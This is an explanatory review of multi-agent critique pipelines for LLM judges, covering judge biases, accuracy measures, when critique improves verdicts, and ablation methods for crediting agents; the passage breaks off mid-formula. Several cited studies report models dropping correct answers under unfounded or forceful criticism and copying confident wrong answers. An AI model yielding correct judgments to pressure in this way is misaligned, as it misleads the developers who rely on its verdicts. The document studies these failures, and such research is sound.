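# Multi-agent critique pipelines for LLM judges: do attack, refinement and rule-checking agents improve accuracy?

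## What an LLM judge is and how its accuracy is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores a text or picks the better of two in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges to rank competing models, filter training data and supply rewards when they train new models. A multi-agent critique pipeline combines the judge with other agents, which are further LLM calls with their own instructions, or sometimes ordinary programs. One agent may attack the judge's reasoning, another may defend or revise the verdict, and another may check it against written rules before the pipeline gives a score. Designers hope the pipeline will match human ratings, or known correct answers, more often than a single judge does. It is hard to tell whether the agents themselves improve accuracy, because a pipeline usually also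 has a longer prompt and uses more computation, and sometimes adds extra training or new evidence, any of which might improve a single judge too.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Human rating is slow and expensive, and they found that GPT-4, a leading model at the time, agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the basic operation as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is what the judge receives with it (the question, a list of criteria, perhaps a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge relies only on these inputs and what it learned in training.

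In pointwise judging, the model scores one text. For example, it might receive a news article about a fire and a three-sentence summary, and be asked to rate the summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5. If the summary puts the fire in the wrong town, a good judge gives it a low score, such as 2. In pairwise judging, the model chooses between two texts. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two chatbots had to explain how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One repeated a phrase about the money supply three times, while the other gave examples about interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, the judge, picked the answer with examples.

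Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes listwise judging, in which the model ranks or selects from more than two texts. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) adds checklists, which break one broad verdict into many narrow ones.

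### Errors of a single judge

Yu traces the move to several agents to two complaints about the lone judge: it has biases, and it offers only one point of view. The errors that matter most are these:

- **Position bias:** the judge prefers an answer because of where it stands, and may change its verdict when the two answers swap places.
- **Verbosity bias:** the judge prefers the longer answer even when the extra words add nothing.
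- **Self-preference:** the judge prefers text written by itself or by a related model.
- **Leniency:** the judge passes work that it should fail.
- **Accepting plausible mistakes:** the judge approves a wrong answer or an invalid step because the explanation sounds right.

The first two have changed a good deal since 2023. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran a swap test on five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and subtracted the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. At most 6 verdicts in 100 changed because of the order, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Some other recent models do worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does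 the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges, changes 14.7% of its verdicts when the order is reversed.

Older and newer judges have shown opposite length biases. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, with human annotators in seven languages. The judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. But the five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding, even when the padded answer is the better one.

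Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favour their own answers but thought the data too limited to establish whether the models had a self-preference. Mikhailov and colleagues found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model that had written the responses. The preference did not extend to every related model, since GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses but marked down GPT-4's.

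Leniency seems harder to remove. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that LLM judges recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate a computer, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one, and the ratio is still about two to one among the strongest judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong acceptances make up 60 to 65% of all errors for the three best small judges.

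LLM judges can also accept plausible mistakes. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof in which a model concluded that certain items were "controlled" because they were operational and were dispensers, but left out the rule connecting those facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step and the LLM judges passed it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions about images by adding an ordinary justification to each answer while keeping the answer itself fixed. Across 14 judges, the average share of wrong answers rejected fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, although it rose for two of the six proprietary models.

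Adding agents is easier to justify for some of these errors than for others. Handling position bias doesn't require a critic, since one can swap the answers and ask the judge again. An agent told to find faults is more useful against leniency and plausible mistakes, provided it can detect the faults.

### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is accuracy on pairs of answers, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred or that is known to be correct. Random guessing scores 50%, so a judge that scores 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

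Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are harmful. A judge that calls everything safe is 90% accurate and useless. F1 guards against this by combining precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that flags eight answers, six of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67. The judge that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. When there are several labels, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. In the test by Mikhailov and colleagues, which allowed ties, always choosing the most common label gave 66.0% accuracy, and only one of the twelve judges did better. But this method had a macro-F1 of 28.3, which nine of the judges exceeded.

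Overall accuracy can also change little when a judge becomes more lenient. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, explanations made judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, while the share of wrong answers they detected fell by about thirteen.

For scores on a scale, the later evidence relies on two measures of human agreement. Spearman rank correlation compares only the order. It ranks the texts once by human score and once by judge score, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each text, and (if there are no tied scores) computes

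ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n texts. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Root mean squared error (RMSE) compares the scores themselves: subtract the human score from the judge's, square the differences, average them and take the square root. Zero is perfect.

Measures of how well a judge ranks summaries and how closely its scores match people's scores can disagree completely. In an invented example with five summaries, Judge A ranks them exactly as people do but scores each one a point too low. Judge B gives them all nearly the same score, but the small differences put them in the reverse of people's order.

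| Summary | People | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| **Spearman** | | 1 | −1 |
| **RMSE** | | 1 | 1.05 |

For Judge A, every d is zero, so Spearman is 1. Every error is −1, so the RMSE is also 1. The two judges look about equally good by RMSE alone, but Judge A would be fine for ranking models, while Judge B's rankings would be misleading. Neither is safe to use where a fixed threshold decides whether a text passes.

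This happens with real judges, in milder form. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which is not the Jain and colleagues paper of the same title, tested six judge models with a lenient role prompt that told them to take a generous stance. On a set of Korean essays, the average RMSE improved from 0.644 to 0.582, but Spearman worsened from 0.504 to 0.478. A developer could present the change as a success or a failure by reporting only one of these numbers.

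### Test sets

You et al. catalogue the five test sets that recur in this literature. SummEval has 1,600 summaries with human quality ratings, and Topical-Chat has 360 dialogue responses, also rated by people. On both, researchers usually report how well the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings.

The other three benchmarks consist of pairs of responses, so the usual measure is accuracy. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one response marked as better. RM-Bench has more than 1,200 items and tests whether judges can detect subtle errors when the responses also differ in style, which helps identify judges that favour polished writing over correctness. JudgeBench has 620 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code in which one answer is objectively correct. You et al. use these three benchmarks to compare published agent systems with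 trained single judges.

The difference between human ratings and known answers matters for critique. Anyone can check a critic's claim that a sum is wrong, but a complaint that a summary is slightly dull may only move the score away from the human raters' opinions.

### The baseline a pipeline must beat

A single judge is one model that gives a verdict without interacting with other agents. The weakest form is one call with a short prompt. The designer can strengthen it by asking the model to reason before it gives a score, supplying a detailed rubric, showing it each pair of answers in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts conflict, or sampling several verdicts and taking a vote. Where a correct answer exists, the prompt can include it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. It approved a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default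 prompt, in 6 when it reasoned first and in 3 when it had a reference solution.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared several of these forms on 400 comparisons with human labels. Combining reasoning, a rubric and swapped order, which took two calls, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the labels by 11.5 points to 69.5%. Asking for reasoning first, in a single call, raised it by 7.3 points. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. This is one author's study of older models, but it suggests that a pipeline that beats a bare prompt by seven points may be no more accurate than a single prompt that asks for reasoning first.

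Asking judges for written reasons doesn't always help either. When Mikhailov and colleagues did so, macro-F1 rose by 1.4 points if the judge handled all criteria in one call and fell by 1.5 points if each criterion had its own call. Much of the rise came from three weak judges that often failed to produce a usable verdict without the reasons. Six of the other nine judges got worse. A fair baseline is therefore the best single-judge set-up for the model in question, which has to be found by testing.

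If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always err together, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Real votes are closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between votes in juries built from Qwen3 models, and of 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax.

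Unlike repeated sampling, a panel uses several judges, often different models, that score independently before a vote or an average combines their scores. Even different models often make mistakes on the same comparisons. Among the five best judges in the *PRIMEAPE* test, when one was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. Their majority vote reached a macro-F1 of 48.9, just under the 49.4 of the best single judge. The rule for combining votes can matter, though. To counter leniency, Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to fail an output.

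All of this takes computation, so the most informative comparison is with a matched-compute baseline, a simpler method that uses the same number of model calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the pipeline. For example, a pipeline that makes six calls should be compared with a single judge or panel that also gets six calls in total.

### What makes a process a critique pipeline

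Many systems have several agents but no critique. You et al. offer a usable test for what they call Agent-as-a-Judge: some step has to obtain evidence, test a specific claim or requirement, or reassess a judgment in light of another check's findings, and a later step has to use the result. Role names, extra calls and voting are not enough by themselves.

Three copies of a model with the role prompts "strict", "lenient" and "neutral" form a panel if each scores the same essay and a program averages the scores, whatever the designer calls the system. If the neutral judge then reads the strict judge's objections and scores the essay again, the system counts as a multi-agent critique pipeline, even with the same model and prompts, because one agent's findings feed into another's verdict. A set of checkers that each test a different requirement also counts, even if they never read one another's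 output.

The category used by You and colleagues is broader than multi-agent critique because it also includes a single judge that runs code or searches the web. In a multi-agent critique pipeline, at least one agent examines another's reasoning or verdict, and its findings can change the final score. Critique still counts when the agent finds nothing wrong and the score stays the same.

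## How attack, refinement and rule-checking agents change a verdict

Suppose the article about the fire reports that a warehouse in Ashby burned down on Tuesday night, that a hospital treated two firefighters for smoke inhalation, and that the fire chief thinks faulty wiring is one possible cause. The summary, which gets the town right this time, reads: "A fire destroyed an Ashby warehouse on Tuesday. It injured two firefighters. Faulty wiring caused the blaze." Human raters give it 3 out of 5 for factual consistency because it presents the fire chief's guess as fact.

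A single judge might give the summary a 4 and stop there. In a multi-agent critique pipeline, the 4 is only a draft:

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | The article, the summary and the scoring instructions | A score of 4, because the town, the day and the number of firefighters match |
| Attack agent | The same material, plus the score and the reasons | Two objections: the article doesn't establish the cause, and "injured" exaggerates smoke inhalation |
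| Defender | All of the above | A reply that concedes the point about the cause but counts hospital treatment as an injury |
| Rule-checking agent | The rubric, the score and the exchange | A warning that the rubric allows at most 3 when a summary states an unsupported claim as fact |
| Refinement agent (the judge again) | Everything so far | A new score of 3, with new reasons |
| Attack agent | The new score and reasons | A statement that it has no further objections, which ends the process |

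If the attack agent had objected again, the pipeline would have run another round. Pipelines like this usually have a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Even this short run takes six model calls, while a single judge takes one. An ordinary program could do part of the rule check, such as confirming that the score is a whole number from 1 to 5.

Role names reveal little about how an agent works. You and colleagues found that the same label can stand for a role prompt, a fixed sequence of steps, a program that decides when to stop, or a component that uses tools. What each agent may see and do is more informative. In *MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays, the attack agent must look only for weaknesses and may not propose a score. Only the judge sees example essays with their scores, so that the examples don't anchor the other agents.

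Designers also have to decide which agent makes the final decision. In the example it is the original judge, as in two real systems, *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) and *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025). In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a separate agent reviews the judge's decision and may override it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes limiting the final judge's discretion in scoring software. For example, once the judge confirms that the attack agent has found a critical resource leak, the program can score no more than 2 for robustness, however good the defence.

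Letting one judge make the final decision settles the disagreement, but it exposes the result to that judge's bias, as *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) points out. A lenient judge can read a correct objection about the wiring and still keep its score of 4.

### Sequential, reciprocal and parallel arrangements

You et al. sort multi-agent judges by how the agents pass on their work. In a sequential arrangement, each agent works on what an earlier one produced. This makes the verdict easy to trace, but an early mistake can determine everything that follows. Suppose the first agent listed the summary's claims but left out the one about wiring. The later agents would check the town, the day and the injuries, find them all acceptable, and never check the wiring claim, which is the only wrong one.

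In a reciprocal arrangement, agents read one another's reasons and may change their own verdicts, so they risk converging on a wrong answer. One judge might give the summary a 3 because of the wiring, read two confident explanations for a 4, and switch. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025), which studied debates on reasoning questions, found that agents often dropped a correct answer and copied another agent's confident wrong one. In a group of three small Qwen models, this happened in 28% of debates. When two answers conflicted, the agents also tended to prefer the longer explanation, even if its logic was weaker.

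Agents in a parallel arrangement work independently, and a rule or another agent combines their results. The other judges can't persuade a dissenting judge to change its score, but a majority vote over scores of 4, 4 and 3 still discards the 3. A different combining rule can give a minority more influence. The panel in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which checks database queries written by LLMs, accepts a query only if every judge accepts it, so one judge can block it.

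Requiring a unanimous vote rejects more faulty queries than a single judge would, but also more sound ones. If three independent judges each accept a sound query 90% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time, all three accept 73% of sound queries and 12.5% of faulty ones. Both effects shrink when the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports highly correlated votes, which suggests that judges often do.

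Many pipelines mix these arrangements. The pipeline in the table is sequential until the refinement agent revises the score, and becomes reciprocal if the attack agent and the judge then respond to each other for several rounds.

### The case for specialised roles

Proponents argue that a model sticks to its first answer. Liang, He and colleagues called this problem Degeneration-of-Thought in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023): once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. In one example, a model was asked how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. It answered three, and gave the same answer after checking its work. In a debate, an opposing agent pointed out that the trip around the large circle adds a turn, which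 makes four. On 200 trick questions of this sort, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% after reflecting on its own answers, 29.5% with a majority vote over several samples and 37.0% with debate.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides newer evidence for the same idea. It tested models on the same errors in their own output and in text from somebody else. Most models had a "blind spot", meaning that they failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct elsewhere. The blind spot rate was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. An attack agent can avoid the blind spot even when it runs on the same model as the judge, because it receives the verdict as somebody else's work.

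*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the blind-spot rate averages 64.5% over fourteen open models and that adding the word "Wait" to the model's output cuts it by 89.3%. This is good evidence that a second look helps, but not that it needs a separate agent. A fair baseline should include a single judge given a similar cue.

The next argument is that opposed roles prevent early agreement. Kim and colleagues base this on research on groupthink, the tendency of human groups to settle on a view without examining it, and on a 1997 experiment in which an assigned critic improved a group's results. So they instruct their attack agent to criticise the score as much as it can. Kumar and colleagues describe an "agreement problem" in an earlier system, in which one agent gave a wrong score with a convincing reason and another accepted it.

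Proponents also expect agents to do narrow tasks better. In an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues argue that assessing every criterion in one pass overloads a judge and makes its scores too coarse to reflect particular flaws. Wahi would divide the work among an agent that collects facts without scoring, one that argues for the text, one that argues against it and one that decides. Separating fact collection from scoring could plausibly make the first agent less likely to pick only the facts that support a generous verdict, but Wahi has not tested the full design and warns that debate can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

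All three arguments explain how critique might correct a wrong verdict. They apply less to verdicts that were already right, which an agent told to find fault will also attack. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, had models answer science questions and then told them, without evidence, that their answers looked wrong. GPT-4o had instructions to revise only when the criticism deserved it, but its accuracy still fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, so it must have given up at least a fifth of its right answers. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, fell only from 98% to 93%. Defenders exist partly to limit such losses.

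### When critique raises accuracy

For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a proof is valid, elementary arithmetic shows when critique pays. A good flip changes a wrong verdict to a right one, and a bad flip does the reverse. Let p be the probability that the judge is right before critique, w the share of wrong verdicts that critique flips, and r the share of right verdicts that it flips. Accuracy after critique is

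p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy:

(1 − p)w − pr

This is positive only if

w/r > p/(1 − p)

A critic improves a judge's accuracy only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects, divided by the share of right verdicts it overturns, exceeds the judge's odds of being right. That ratio must be above 1.5 for a judge with 60% accuracy, above 4 for one with 80%, and above 9 for one with 90%.

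Take a critique process with w = 0.3 and r = 0.1, which flips wrong verdicts three times as often as right ones:

| Accuracy before | Good flips per 100 verdicts | Bad flips per 100 verdicts | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 60% |
| 60% | 12 | 6 | 66% |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 78% |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 84% |

A judge that starts at 60% accuracy gains 6 points, and one that starts at 80% loses 2. The break-even accuracy is w/(w + r), here 75%, where w is the share of wrong verdicts the critic corrects and r is the share of right verdicts it overturns. A critic that helps a weak judge can therefore harm a strong one, because the strong judge has fewer errors to correct and more right verdicts to lose.

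Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same relation for models that revise their own answers. In their test on school mathematics, they simply asked each question again. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 33.8% of its wrong answers and replaced 4.4% of its right answers with wrong ones, a ratio of about 7.7. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and replaced 3.2% of its right ones, a ratio of about 7.5. Although the ratios were similar, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.0%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo would have needed a ratio of nearly 15 to keep its accuracy from falling.

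Telling a model to be more critical can make it correct more wrong answers but also abandon more right ones. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct to find errors, the average share of wrong answers it corrected across three tests rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. Based on these averages, the break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good, fell from about 76% to about 60%. These figures come from one small model from 2024 and will differ for others.

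Tone and subject matter also affect how often a critique overturns a right answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) found that an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 abandon more right answers without any gain in accuracy. It also measured bad flip rates of 2.1% on mathematics and 30.1% on questions about cause and effect, so a developer can't assume that a critic tested on mathematics will be as safe on other subjects.

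The share of wrong verdicts that critique reverses (w) and the share of right verdicts it reverses (r) both depend on how often the attack agent objects and how often the judge accepts the objection. Suppose the agent objects to 80% of wrong verdicts and 20% of right ones, and the judge accepts half of all objections. Then w is 0.4, r is 0.1, and critique helps any judge below 80% accuracy. If the agent instead objects to every verdict and the judge still accepts half of the objections, both rates are 0.5, and critique helps only judges below 50% accuracy. An attack agent that always objects is therefore useful only if the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

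Judges do not reliably keep correct verdicts when challenged. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added remarks that contradicted the verdicts of judges assessing AI agents. A hesitant remark from somebody who admitted to only skimming the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, and a more forceful one overturned 31%. At the 31% rate, critique would make any judge above about 76% accuracy worse even if it corrected every error. An attack agent that objects selectively should do less damage than these remarks, which always opposed the judge.

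Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reached a matching conclusion from experiments on code and logic puzzles. Critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The rule is tentative because they tested only five pairings of models, but it fits the arithmetic because a better critic objects to fewer right verdicts and a judge that checks claims accepts fewer bad objections.

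Published flip rates aren't always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Chang and Geng divide bad flips by the number of answers that were initially right, as r does here. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides by all answers. For the judge in the table that starts at 80% accuracy, the same bad flips give a rate of 10% by the first method and 8% by the second. A pipeline that votes over several revised answers can also become more accurate even when the individual revisions do net harm.

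Adding more rounds doesn't make up for a poor critic. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if w and r stay the same from round to round, accuracy tends towards w/(w + r), whatever the starting accuracy. With the rates in the table, a judge that starts at 60% goes to 66%, then 69.6%, while one that starts at 80% goes to 78%, then 76.8%, and both approach 75%. Real rates may change as the easy errors disappear and the arguments become repetitive. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, a single critique produced most of the gain, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

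## How ablations assign credit to each agent

If a pipeline with an attack agent, a refinement agent and a rule-checking agent beats a single judge, the gain may come from one agent, from two that work well together, or from the extra computation alone. Developers usually investigate with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. Two reasonable ablation methods can produce very different estimates of the same agent's contribution.

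### Removing or adding an agent

The most common ablation removes one agent and runs the rest of the pipeline. If accuracy falls from 78% to 75% without the attack agent, the developer credits that agent with three points. This helps the developer decide whether to keep the agent in a finished pipeline, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell. Removing the attack agent from the pipeline that scored the fire summary also reduces the number of calls, shortens the text the judge reads before its final score, and leaves the judge with instructions to weigh missing objections. Any of these changes could lower accuracy even if the objections were worthless.

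Removing one agent can be especially misleading when a system depends on two opposing agents. The judge in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* receives arguments from a positive agent and a negative agent before it accepts or rejects a piece of writing. Without the positive agent, it recognised only 7.40% of the good responses. Without the negative agent, its recall was 100% and its precision 50.03%, which is what a judge would get by accepting everything in a test set where half the responses are good. The paper concludes that the debate is the cornerstone of the system. But a judge given only one side may simply follow it, and a single judge with neither agent might do much better than both of these versions.

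The opposite ablation adds one agent to a single judge. It shows whether the agent is useful alone, but it underestimates an agent that depends on another, such as an attack agent whose objections have no effect until another agent revises the verdict. The added agent also requires at least one more call, so the fair comparison is with a single judge given the same number of extra calls.

Developers can also add a second copy of an existing agent. *Debate as Reward* (2026) did this with a judge of research ideas. Without its critic, the judge had a precision of 0.897 and a recall of 0.322, for an F1 of 0.47. With an extra analyst and an extra critic, precision was higher, at 0.924, but recall was lower, at 0.200, for an F1 of 0.33. The larger committee rejected too many good ideas, so developers can't infer the value of two critics from the value of one.

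### Changing the role or the messages

A developer can avoid some of the problems of removing an agent by keeping it and making its role neutral. The number of calls stays the same and the context stays about as long, so a change in accuracy probably comes from the role. Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test on their devil's advocate. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried it on a question-answering system that gives each agent an expert role. Accuracy was 53.4% with the experts and 54.4% when every agent was a plain "assistant". The roles had little chance to change the answer, because the agents agreed unanimously and immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. A neutral-role test can't show whether the conversation itself is worth the extra computation, because both versions include it.

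To test whether the discussion helps, the developer keeps an agent's role but removes its exchange with the other agents. *Beyond Consensus*, the study with the Korean essays, did this by running its strict judge alone. If the strict judge alone matches the full debate, the prompt accounts for the result and the discussion adds nothing. But a lone judge also uses fewer calls, so a cleaner test keeps every agent, has each one score independently and averages the scores.

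Hiding part of the messages between agents can show which part matters. *Beyond Consensus* let its judges read each other's reasons but not each other's scores, to test whether seeing the scores made the judges converge. Such masks can hide more than intended; this one, for example, replaced every number in the written reasons, including dates and quantities that judges had cited as evidence.

A placebo ablation replaces an agent's whole message with an irrelevant one of similar length. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) did this in debates among five copies of a small Llama model, using messages about other questions. On difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with irrelevant ones, so the content of the messages made little difference to accuracy.

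In another of these tests, debate appeared to beat voting but scored below the placebo. Each agent received some clues that pointed to a wrong answer and some private clues that, pooled with the others, pointed to the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, 7.3 points above the estimate for a vote among agents that didn't talk. But debate with irrelevant messages scored 24.8%, about what random guessing would have scored (25%). When agents shared the wrong answer with the peers around them, they abandoned it 4.4% of the time in real debate and 63.0% of the time when they read irrelevant messages. The placebo used 48% more tokens in this test, so it wasn't a perfect control, but the 7.3-point gain still doesn't show that debate helped the agents pool their clues.

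Two other kinds of replacement are useful when agents run on different models or have special training. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fills each of four positions (planning, reasoning, action and reflection) with either a small default model or the model under test. This measures how much a better model helps in each position, but not whether the system needs that position, because no position is ever left empty. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) keeps an agent in the pipeline but stops its training while the other agents continue to learn, which separates the benefit of training the agent from the benefit of having it.

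### Testing every combination

With three agents there are eight possible set-ups, from the judge alone to the full pipeline. These accuracies are invented:

| Agents added to the judge | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70 |
| Attack (A) | 70 |
| Refinement (R) | 71 |
| Rule check (C) | 74 |
| A and R | 75 |
| A and C | 74 |
| R and C | 75 |
| A, R and C | 78 |

The full pipeline gains 8 points over the judge alone. Here is how three methods divide the credit:

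| Method | Attack | Refinement | Rule check | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one agent from the full pipeline | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Add one agent to the judge | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 8 |

The credits measured by removing agents add up to two points more than the pipeline's total gain, and those measured by adding agents add up to three points less. Refinement appears to be the most valuable agent under removal, while under addition the rule check appears most valuable and the attack agent appears useless.

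The methods disagree because the agents interact. Attack adds nothing alone and refinement adds 1 point, but together they add 5, so 4 points depend on having both. Removal counts those 4 points twice, since taking away either agent loses them, while addition never counts them. The agents' gains also overlap slightly. The separate gains (0 + 1 + 4 = 5) plus the 4 joint points would bring the judge from 70 to 79, but the full pipeline reaches only 78, perhaps because the rule check catches some errors that the other two agents would have fixed anyway. Removal subtracts this lost point three times, once for each agent, so its total is 5 + 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 10.

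The Shapley value splits joint gains and losses equally among the agents that produce them. Attack gets half of the 4 joint points and bears a third of the lost point, so its credit is 0 + 2 − 0.33 = 1.67. One can reach the same number by adding the agents in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it joins. Over the six possible orders, attack contributes 0, 0, 4, 3, 0 and 3 points, an average of 1.67. In general, for a set N of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

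φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S of the other agents, |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v is the accuracy that a group reaches with the judge.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the only fair division rule for such games. "Fair" here means that the credits add up to the whole gain, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that never changes the result gets none, and credits from separate tasks can be added together. Some developers now also use the method in training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases each agent's reward partly on its Shapley credit, so that an agent isn't fully rewarded for other agents' work.

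Removing agents one at a time can also give them too little credit. Suppose that two attack agents find the same errors, and that either one alone raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. Removing one leaves accuracy at 75%, because the other still finds the same errors, so both get zero credit. Shapley values would give each agent 2.5 points.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared the credit each agent gets from removal with its exact Shapley value. They used 50 medical questions and three agents that worked on separate parts of each answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of credits was only 0.575. Removal might do worse in a critique pipeline, because taking out an agent there also disrupts a conversation, which these agents did not have.

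Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of set-ups doubles with each added agent. Five agents need 32 set-ups, while removing one agent at a time needs only six. In the medical test, the exact method took 95.9 calls per question and removal took 54.8. Jiang and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer calls, in which a language model reads the record of one run and traces which agent supplied each part of the answer. This method took 13.7 calls per question and its results had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact values, but it depends on the language model tracing the sources correctly.

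Even exact Shapley values average over set-ups that nobody would use, such as a refinement agent with no objections to consider, and they ignore the order in which the agents work. They are also the wrong guide for deciding whether to drop an agent. In the invented example, the attack agent's Shapley value is 1.67 points, but dropping it would lower accuracy by 3 points, which is the figure the removal method gives. None of these methods separates the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the extra computation it uses, since each added agent makes its own model calls.

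### Counting flips and testing pairs

A developer can also record the verdict before and after each agent acts, and count how often it flips from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This needs only one run of the pipeline, and the net flips at each step add up to the total gain in correct verdicts. But this method credits the agent that changed the verdict, even if an earlier agent's work led to the change. If the attack agent finds the unsupported claim about the wiring and the verdict changes only when the rule-checking agent cites the rubric, the rule-checking agent gets the credit.

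Some flips would also happen without any critique, as they did when Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked each mathematics question again. The useful comparison is therefore with a repeat call that contains no criticism. A critic that corrects 35% of wrong verdicts adds little if the judge would have corrected 34% on a second try.

Flips matter for statistics too, because the same gain can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many verdicts changed. Suppose a pipeline and a single judge each assess the 620 pairs in JudgeBench. McNemar's test ignores the pairs where both are right or both are wrong and asks whether good flips outnumber bad ones by more than chance would explain. With b good flips and c bad ones, it computes

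z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

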